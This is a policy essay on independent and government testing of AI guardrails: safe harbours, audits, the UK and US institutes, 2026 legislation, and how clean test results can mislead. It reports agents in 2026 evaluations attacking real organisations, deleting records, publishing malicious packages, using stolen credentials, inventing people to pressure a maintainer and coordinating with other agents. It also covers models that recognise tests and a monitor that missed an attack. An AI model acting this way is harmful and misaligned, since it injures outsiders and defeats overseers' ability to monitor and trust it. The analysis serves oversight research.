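Progress on safe harbours has been mostly voluntary. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, published a standard promise of protection that organisations can make to people who test their AI systems in good faith. It extends protection for security research to research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. But it protects researchers only if the company that owns the system adopts it.

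OpenAI's policies still reflect the older division between security and safety. On its security page, OpenAI invites hackers "acting in good faith" to report vulnerabilities and offers them rewards, but under its usage rules, trying to get around its safeguards may lead to a warning. A researcher who finds that the model will explain how to make a poison therefore has more reason to hesitate before reporting it than one who finds a way to read other people's chats.

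### Depth and breadth

Auditors and volunteers would tend to find different failures. Suppose a developer switches off its biology classifiers for one large customer. Volunteers can't discover this because they don't have that customer's account, but an auditor at AAL-2 might find it in the records of release decisions. Auditors can also learn that staff ignored an alarm or that the published tests used an easier version of the filter. These are failures of the company rather than the software, and an attack on the public product will rarely expose them.

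Volunteers have the advantage when finding a flaw requires knowledge that the developer's staff and auditors lack. Longpre estimated that about a billion people were using these systems, in dozens of languages, and doubted that company teams had a fluent speaker of each. A filter might stop a dangerous question in English but miss the same question in Amharic. A nurse, a locksmith or a tax lawyer may also notice a harmful answer that looks harmless to a machine-learning engineer.

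The number of testers also matters. If each tester independently has a one-in-500 chance of finding a particular flaw, ten testers will find it about 2% of the time and a thousand will find it about 86% of the time. This calculation overstates the advantage of a large group, because skilled auditors have better odds than the average volunteer, and people who repeat the same familiar tricks are hardly independent. Still, it explains why a small expert team can work for weeks and miss something that a stranger finds in an afternoon.

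The two proposals are compatible, and their supporters mostly treat them that way. Longpre calls outside and in-house testing complementary, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours. A developer with a limited budget may still have to choose between them. An audit is more useful when people doubt the company's word, and having more people try to break the product is more useful when they trust the company but fear that it has overlooked something.

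### The main objections

Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears, at least for large developers. Gomez and colleagues reported a gap of 110 days between major model releases. At that rate, an AAL-1 audit of each model would cost a company roughly $1 million to $2 million a year. A careful developer that pays for audits also loses ground unfairly to a careless one that doesn't, which is one reason the paper recommends that the whole industry take part. The shortage of experts that the Frontier Model Forum described is harder to solve. The paper suggests training academics and letting specialist firms work under a lead auditor, but developing experienced biosecurity auditors takes more than a few months, even with a generous budget.

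An audit can also be out of date before anyone reads it. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each certificate name the model version and settings it covers, and lapse automatically when the developer makes an important change. That would stop people from relying on an old result, but the changed model would still need a new audit, and nobody has agreed which changes count as important.

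Clean rooms, monitored laptops and penalties for auditors who disclose what they learn all reduce the risk of leaks. A more ambitious approach lets the auditor run tests inside a sealed part of a chip, so that the developer can't see the questions and the auditor can't copy the model. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For the largest models, developers still have to trust people and contracts. Volunteers have no company secrets to leak, but they may publish a working jailbreak before the developer can fix it. The safe-harbour proposals therefore protect only those who follow disclosure rules.

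Letting anyone test a system could also leave its developer with too many poor reports. A standard form would help, because an engineer can quickly discard a report that leaves out the steps needed to reproduce the flaw. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a fuller scheme at the 2024 workshop, in which software checks each claim automatically and a separate process settles disputes about whether something counts as a flaw. The dispute process matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on poisons went too far, while a program that reveals a password has plainly failed. It is still unclear how well the scheme would cope with thousands of weak reports.

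The hardest objection is that malicious users can claim to be researchers. Safe harbours have limits. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, written for security research, excludes conduct such as extortion and tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. *Frontier AI Auditing* would make testers show in a dispute that they had met the conditions, and would refuse protection to anyone who misused sensitive information. This works for lawsuits, because a court can look back at what the person did. It works less well for account bans, because a developer has to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone asking about pathogens, and an honest tester and a terrorist may type the same words.

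The letter's independent reviewers could get round this by approving testers in advance, so that the developer knows which accounts to leave alone. This would lose some of the openness that made the proposal attractive, because the nurse who comes across a dangerous answer by accident will not have applied. For most flaws, a developer could reasonably accept the extra risk and let anybody test. For biological weapons, where one successful "test" could give the wrong person what he needs, prior approval seems worth having fewer testers, provided someone other than the developer grants it.

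## The case for testing under public authority

A government could grant that approval, because it can check who a tester is and prosecute one who lies. Supporters of public authority would give the government a much larger role. Some want government scientists to test the most dangerous systems. Others would have the state license private assessors and require developers to give them access. Under either plan, developers could no longer avoid assessment by choosing not to invite an assessor.

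### The trouble with testing by invitation

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies share their unreleased models voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to maintain good relations with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

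This dependence affects the quality of the tests as well as what assessors say about them. Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and reach its request limit before they can finish a large test. Chan thinks these shortages follow from the voluntary arrangement. An inspector with a legal right to a month of testing could insist on getting it.

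Voluntary testing also misses the developers that most need it. Suppose three of five developers have sound guardrails and ask outsiders to test them, while the other two suspect theirs are weak and decline. The public sees three good reports and concludes that the industry is in good shape. A legal duty to undergo testing would mainly affect the two that declined.

If an AI agent breaks into a bank, the bank's customers suffer, although they never chose the agent or relied on its guardrails. Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people meet AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that use it, rather than through the developers. They can't protect themselves by switching to a safer model, and few of them will know which model was involved. In spring 2026, about three in four Californians said in a Carnegie Endowment survey that government should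 require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This is evidence that people want testing, but not that testing works.

A state also has legal powers that private bodies lack. If a private assessor suspects that a developer has switched off a filter for one customer, the assessor can ask for the records, but an investigator with statutory powers can demand them, and a court can punish a company that destroys them. Testing can also depend on secret knowledge that governments hold. To judge a biology filter, for example, a tester has to know which missing information is still holding would-be weapon makers back.

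Something similar is happening in cybersecurity. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, he would have to buy the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each and bid against the governments of Russia and North Korea, so a hundred flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million. A government with its own security agencies is much better placed to build such a test and keep its contents from leaking.

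Finally, companies usually invite outside testers in just before a model's public release, which may be too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing them. "A smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already," wrote Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research. Companies have little reason to invite outsiders in during training, so the law would probably have to require outside testing at that stage.

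Not all of these arguments require a government laboratory. A law compelling developers to admit private assessors would solve the problem of refused access. When testing depends on classified knowledge, the state has to do it or give security clearances to people who can. Neither solution includes the power to stop a release, which lawmakers would have to grant separately.

### The British and American institutes

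The UK AI Security Institute has come further than any other public tester, even though it has no legal powers over developers. It is a research body within the government's science and technology department. By May 2024, about six months after its launch, it had more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it wanted to test.

UK AISI gets access to companies' models by agreement. Its blog describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that covers safeguard testing. Some of this access goes well beyond what a customer could see. In July 2026, the institute reported on its attacks against the monitors that leading companies use internally to watch their AI systems, which is a strong example for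 the view that voluntary access can work. The institute doesn't need the developer's permission to test open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download.

The institute publishes evaluations of named models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and software that lets others run similar tests. Some of its findings are unfavorable to the companies. In September 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

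Its weakness is that developers can refuse to cooperate. The institute can't require them to provide a model, share the records behind a safety claim or answer its questions, and it can't delay a launch. If a company offers a model one week before release, the institute has only that week to test it.

Government testers can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the institute's AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute later investigated why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. It disclosed the incident itself and changed its security. Still, if a law sent every dangerous model to a public laboratory, public safety would depend partly on how well that laboratory contained them.

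The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency better known for measurement than for enforcement. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

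Even CAISI's supporters in Congress have proposed giving it modest powers. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* describes a bill that would authorise CAISI to write guidance and performance benchmarks, and would let government laboratories help evaluate AI systems. The standards would be voluntary, so developers who disagreed with them could ignore them.

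### What the law required by December 2026

The European Union comes closest to what supporters of public authority want. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power when a developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the model complies with the Act, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can request access to the model through its programming interface and to its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

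However, the Act leaves routine evaluation to the developer and does not require an outsider to test each model before release. The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. A signatory may skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It may also do so if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none, so the current shortage of evaluators can excuse a company from independent testing.

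California is regulating AI auditors before requiring audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law will have to register from January 2029. These auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations" credentialed by the state.

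Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to hire independent testers. SB 53, California's main law on advanced models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. According to the California Legislature, developers also send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and these assessments are exempt from public records requests. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, likewise relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

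Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that California's SB 1119, signed the day after the auditor laws, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. State law does not require audits of more powerful models, even those that can break into a bank's computer systems. This difference probably reflects which harms legislators find it easiest to agree on, but SB 1119 shows that they consider compulsory audits possible.

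The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that officials could change by rule. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, "large" developers would undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. "Very large" developers would face continuing assessment by licensed verifiers. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, notes that these developers would themselves hire the verifiers. An under secretary of commerce would be in charge of licensing the verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

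| Law or proposal | Who must be assessed | By whom | From when | Who selects the assessor | What is published | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models, if the Commission decides to evaluate them | Commission staff or independent experts | August 2026 | The Commission | No general duty to publish the evaluation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
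| EU code of practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions | Qualified external evaluators | When a company signs | The developer | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed | None of its own; the Act's fines stand behind it |
| California SB 53 | Nobody, by outsiders | The developer assesses itself | In force | Not applicable | Safety frameworks; internal-use assessments stay confidential | Civil penalty, enforced by the state attorney general |
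| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Nobody; the laws regulate auditors | Registered auditors or credentialed verifiers | Registration from January 2029, unless officials bring it forward | The developer, if it wants an audit | Details of registered auditors | Unregistered auditors may not sell covered audits |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Large and very large developers | Independent auditors; licensed verifiers for the very large | No date until it passes | The developer | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the section on transparency |

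The EU can act now, while most American duties to submit to outside assessment exist only on paper, an important difference that the fourth column from the left does not show. Of these authorities, only the EU picks the assessor itself.

Another approach in Congress would have the government do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme that developers of the most advanced systems would have to join. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on AI legislation.

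### California's November recommendations

Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The recommendations he had sought from four experts on audits and embedded assessors came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations call for the state to set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

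The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. CalMatters adds that the state would license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill, and consider assigning auditors to companies. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days now. CalMatters does not list embedded assessors, although testing a model throughout its training would seem to require a standing presence at the company.

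All of this is advice. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His promise, as quoted, leaves out compulsory audits, which would do the most to improve guardrail testing. A shutdown power is useful once someone knows that a model is dangerous, and without regular testing the state may not find out until people have been harmed.

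A ballot measure proposed in January 2026 was more ambitious. It would create a California AI Safety Commission, a new independent state body with authority to regulate companies that do advanced AI research in the state (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). A standing commission could build up its own expertise and institutional memory, whereas an agency with many other duties might have to relearn the subject after each scandal.

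### Do governments know enough?

Critics doubt that officials can judge this technology. At a December debate in Washington, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who favours federal rules, questioned whether existing agencies had the necessary expertise. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

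UK AISI partly answers the first doubt, since a government hired capable people and produced technical work that developers use. The licensing model also reduces the number of experts the state needs, because private verifiers do the daily testing. The state still needs some experts, because officials who can't run a test themselves may end up approving whatever the verifiers report.

Schruers's point is harder to dismiss, because a law that requires an "independent audit" without specifying what must be audited could result in a lot of paperwork. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations which undergo an assessment to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum. But standards seldom exist before testing begins, because engineers learn what makes a test useful by running tests. A state can start with narrow duties, such as proving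 that customers get the same filters the company tested, while the harder standards develop.

### Politics and capture

A public tester answers to politicians, who can favour their friends and particular industries. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Both the administration and the bill's sponsor were Republican.

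A case at the Commerce Department, which would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, is a more specific reason for caution. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report on Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said that Commerce had followed proper procedure, and the account doesn't prove otherwise. But it does show how quickly a powerful company can get the attention of the officials who are supposed to police it or its customers.

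Supporters of public testing can answer that no single office should hold all the power. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in could also enforce the penalties, so a friendly administration in Washington couldn't shield a developer from all enforcement. Other governments can also test models. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, and Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California's. That combined influence would matter for a country like Britain, which has expert testers but few of the companies whose models they need.

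Capture can also happen without threats. Companies lobby over the wording of laws, and officials who know the technology may come from the industry or hope to work there. Paul Christiano, for example, joined OpenAI's safety committee while keeping his government post. There are so few experts that a strict ban on such moves might leave the state with nobody to hire.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed required outside reviews. The company may want its rivals to pay for the same precautions, which is a good reason for a careful developer to support a law, though a cynic will say it also wants rules it has helped to shape. Whether it supports provisions that would reduce its control, such as an auditor it did not choose, would be a better test of its sincerity.

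### Rules that arrive too late

California's auditor registration was due to begin more than two years after Newsom signed it into law. If developers keep releasing major models about every 110 days, they will have time to release seven more in that period. Congress is slower, and the FRONTIER Act had not become law by December. None of the three speakers at the Washington debate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but not the two-thirds they would need to override a president's veto.

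Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has championed licensed verifiers, thinks a legislature could pass one law and not have to update it as testing methods change. The law would set only the goal, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Competing verifiers would devise the tests and improve them as models changed, and the government would revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed in practice.

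This would work well for failures that happen often. If a verifier keeps approving filters that teenagers get past in an afternoon, officials will notice. Catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could look as good as a strict one for years, and revoking its licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm. Officials would therefore have to check the verifiers' work directly, for example by secretly testing some of the same systems. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps early.

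Federal law can also restrict what states do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred them from adding "new substantive obligations" on outside audits and incident reporting. Schruers argues that companies need one national standard, and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's November outline would instead preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. A national minimum seems safer while nobody knows which kind of audit works, because states could try different ones. The cost to small firms would be limited, since the bill covers only developers that spend heavily on the most powerful models.

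### An audit as a legal shield

The most troubling objection is that a government credential could protect developers more than the public. Under one of California's new laws, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq. Suppose a verifier approves a biology filter in March, and in June someone gets past it and injures people. The developer can tell the court that it hired a state-approved expert and followed the advice. The victims may then recover less than if nobody had tested the filter.

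Such a rule has a sensible purpose. California doesn't require audits, so it has to give developers a reason to pay for one, and a company that invited scrutiny arguably deserves better treatment than one that avoided it. But the protection in court may not depend on how strict the audit was. If a lenient verifier gives the same protection as a thorough one, a developer that wants legal cover will hire the lenient one.

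Legislators could limit the damage by tying the protection to what the verifier examined. An audit of one version's biology filter would then give no defence if a later version failed or the harm came from a cyberattack. A developer that hid information from its verifier would lose the protection altogether. Making audits compulsory would remove much of the need to offer the protection as a reward, because companies don't usually get reduced liability for obeying the law.

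## The case that outside testing can also mislead

Sceptics of outside testing worry about honest audits at least as much as lenient ones that developers knowingly buy for legal cover, because readers can conclude too much from either. Customers tend to discount a developer's praise for its own filter, but they may trust it once an independent tester has found nothing wrong. If the filter is in fact weak, the test has only led more people to rely on it.

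### What a clean result shows

Suppose a certain kind of request gets past a biology filter one time in 20. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing the filter hold. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent tries is 0.95ⁿ, and the tester needs 59 tries to bring that below 5%.

The same calculation shows the limit of what a clean result can prove. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p comes from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the filter may still fail once in 1,000 requests. If users sent a million requests of this kind a year, that could mean 1,000 dangerous answers, which sounds much worse than "no failures in 3,000 trials" even though both describe the same test.

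Some failures are rare enough for an outside tester to miss. Irregular, the firm that measured Astra's hacking ability, also builds cyber tests for other developers, and in 2026 it found that some models under test had attacked real organisations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts such cases at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and 3,000 runs would give only about a 12% chance. Irregular says that its work on a new model typically involves at least thousands of simulations, with results due in two or three days.

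Even these figures hold only if the runs are independent and the test covers the right situations. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from one scenario, so a tester who left that scenario out could have run the others 70,000 times and still missed those four attacks.

The 3/n bound does not hold against a determined attacker, because it applies only to requests drawn from the same pool as the test, and an attacker chooses his own. Even if he learned nothing from his failures and each try had a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, he would have a 95% chance of getting through within 3,000 tries, which a program can make quickly unless the developer bans the account. A real attacker studies each refusal, changes his approach and, once something works, reuses it until somebody fixes the flaw. His success rate may then be close to 100%, even if the tester accurately reported 3,000 trials without a failure.

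The best reply is that testers can report how hard they tried as well as how often the filter failed. "Three specialists with full access failed for six weeks" gives a reader some idea of how much effort an attack would take, which a failure rate on stock questions does not. Testers can also measure a test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects a problem that exists. Sensitivity was the main point on which METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic in its review of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage.

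Testing a detector on known failures is one way to measure its sensitivity. Anthropic did this in September 2026, using attacks its models had carried out during tests. Its new monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the attacks reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5 because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. If that monitor had been the only check, its clean report would have been very weak evidence that no attack had occurred.

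### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that testers now have to guess how a model that knows it is being observed would behave elsewhere. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

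Testers can't assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer than it is. The usual fear is that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards, but something closer to the reverse happened in the 2026 incidents, when Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were a simulation.

Testers also can't rely on a model's own statements about what it believed. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to a faulty test set-up, because its models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

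Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate may be progress, but it doesn't show whether the newer models would have stopped if the target were real or are simply better at recognizing tests.

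UK AISI ran into the same difficulty after an incident of its own. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, while three other models did so in 0–13%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. A reader who sees only the percentages has little hope of working out which explanation is right, since two organisations that studied the incident closely can't agree.

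Defenders of testing can point out that researchers discovered all this by testing. Researchers can also replay tests with altered evidence and study a model's internal activations, so they don't have to rely only on the model's own account. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much about behaviour outside the tested settings, but he also sees fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. Test awareness is probably also a smaller problem for some guardrails than for alignment, because a simple filter that reads one message at a time has little information about who sent it or why.

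### What the NIST proof establishes

Attackers change their methods after a test, and a 2026 announcement that seems to show they will always find a way through goes further than the theorem behind it. On 9 June, NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The narrower theorem is in Vassilev's preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), whose journal version came out in May 2026.

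Vassilev starts with an ideal system that accepts text of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some prompts. He argues that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. He also defines a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

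For any number n, the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is more than n bits long" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt. If the checker could confirm the statement for one of these prompts, somebody could write a program that searches through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs and outputs the first prompt confirmed. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of instructions, so for large n it is far shorter than n bits. It would then output a prompt that no program of its length can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never confirm such a statement for large n, although infinitely many are true.

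This applies Gregory Chaitin's 1974 form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to blocked prompts. Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. This version assumes that the system has access to every algorithm that outputs a text within that limit.

Right after the first theorem, Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". That doesn't follow. The truth that the checker can't confirm is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about that. The policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. A filter that refused every request would be useless, but it would satisfy the assumptions and no prompt could evade it.

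NIST's conclusion requires a further premise, perhaps that a useful system must answer some requests whose purpose it can't determine. Vassilev has informal reasons for believing something like this, chiefly the ambiguity of human language and the growing number of published attacks. These are good reasons to doubt that any useful guardrail is perfect, but they are not part of the proof. The proof also gives no estimate of how long an attacker would need, which is what someone deciding whether to release a model would most want to know.

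Vassilev's practical advice is sound whether or not one accepts the theorem. He wants red teams to keep searching for new attacks, developers to update their guardrails against each one, and operators to plan for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack take more resources than attackers have. This is a reason to test more, rather than rely on a certificate that a developer earns once and keeps.

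### Narrowing an audit until it passes

Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company uses an audit, even an accurate one, as cover for things the auditors never examined. "Safety-washing" is a broader term for passing off publicity or general product improvements as progress on safety.

Suppose a developer suspects that its biology filter is weak in long conversations. It hires a respected firm, and they agree to test the filter for four days using only single questions, in English, from a standard account. The filter passes. The firm writes an accurate report that lists these limits, and the developer announces that independent experts have tested its biology protections. Both statements are true, but the public now believes the testing was more thorough than it was.

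Real assessments can be nearly as short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. OpenAI may have been in a hurry rather than trying to weaken the test, but a rushed test misses the same things either way.

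A developer can also narrow what the assessor reads. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Someone who heard only that METR had reviewed the report might assume that it had examined the company's records.

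Developers can also adjust the pass mark. OpenAI itself wrote the severity criteria that outside attacks on Astra failed to meet. Developers can train on standard benchmarks too, and Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that this may be the reason when every model scores 95%. If so, the score is weak evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar request.

One reply is that a narrow audit misleads only readers who don't know it is narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues began by stating what they had seen and what rights Anthropic had over the text. SecureBio disclosed its lost day because AEF-1 includes questions for evaluators about their working conditions. Some assessments are also becoming broader. METR's agreement to investigate the attacks by Anthropic's models runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees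 to share confidential information.

This defense works better for careful assessors than for the companies that quote them. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". Stating a limit on page one of a report does no good if the developer's announcement leaves it out. Assessors could require in their contracts that any public mention of their work include its main limits. An honest developer would need to add only one sentence to comply.

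### When the test itself does harm

Capability tests usually run with some guardrails switched off, so the test environment has to contain whatever the model does. In 2026 several environments failed to do this, and some of the failures involved outside testers.

Anthropic began checking its old tests in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the environment Irregular had built, Claude models had been solving hacking exercises against fictional companies. The models had internet access, though they had been told they didn't, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

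One fictional company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later summary, the model also deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security firm's stolen credentials to get further into that firm's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. In replays the model usually continued, so it may have stopped by chance.

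Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The company found it in August while collecting files for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts for more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no other developer could search on that scale. The two victims Anthropic had been able to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing.

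Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Three competing developers relied on the same contractor, so the same mistake in its network settings affected all of them. A mistake in its measurements might have given all three the same false reassurance.

UK AISI's failure was different because it had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That is thousands of times the rate Irregular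 gives for its own simulations. The same model can evidently look very safe or very dangerous depending on the exercise.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's general security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. One agent had left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The 122 runs were therefore not independent trials, and any failure rate calculated from them has to allow for that.

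By the end of August, METR had no evidence that agents had attacked outsiders during its tests, but human attackers had targeted METR itself. Thieves stole a key to public models in March, and in May intruders probed its systems but failed to reach internal data (METR, 2026). Mreža's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora* reports a warning from the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that every new route into a model for outside testers is also an opportunity for theft or espionage.

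| Organisation | What went wrong | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Unintended internet access; a fictional target with a real company's name | Disabled the faulty exercise, expanded human review of what models do, set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment, and planned to recheck names before each run |
| Anthropic | Didn't verify its contractor's set-up or watch the runs live | Added live monitoring, set requirements for outside testers who run unreleased models without cyber guardrails, and added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests |
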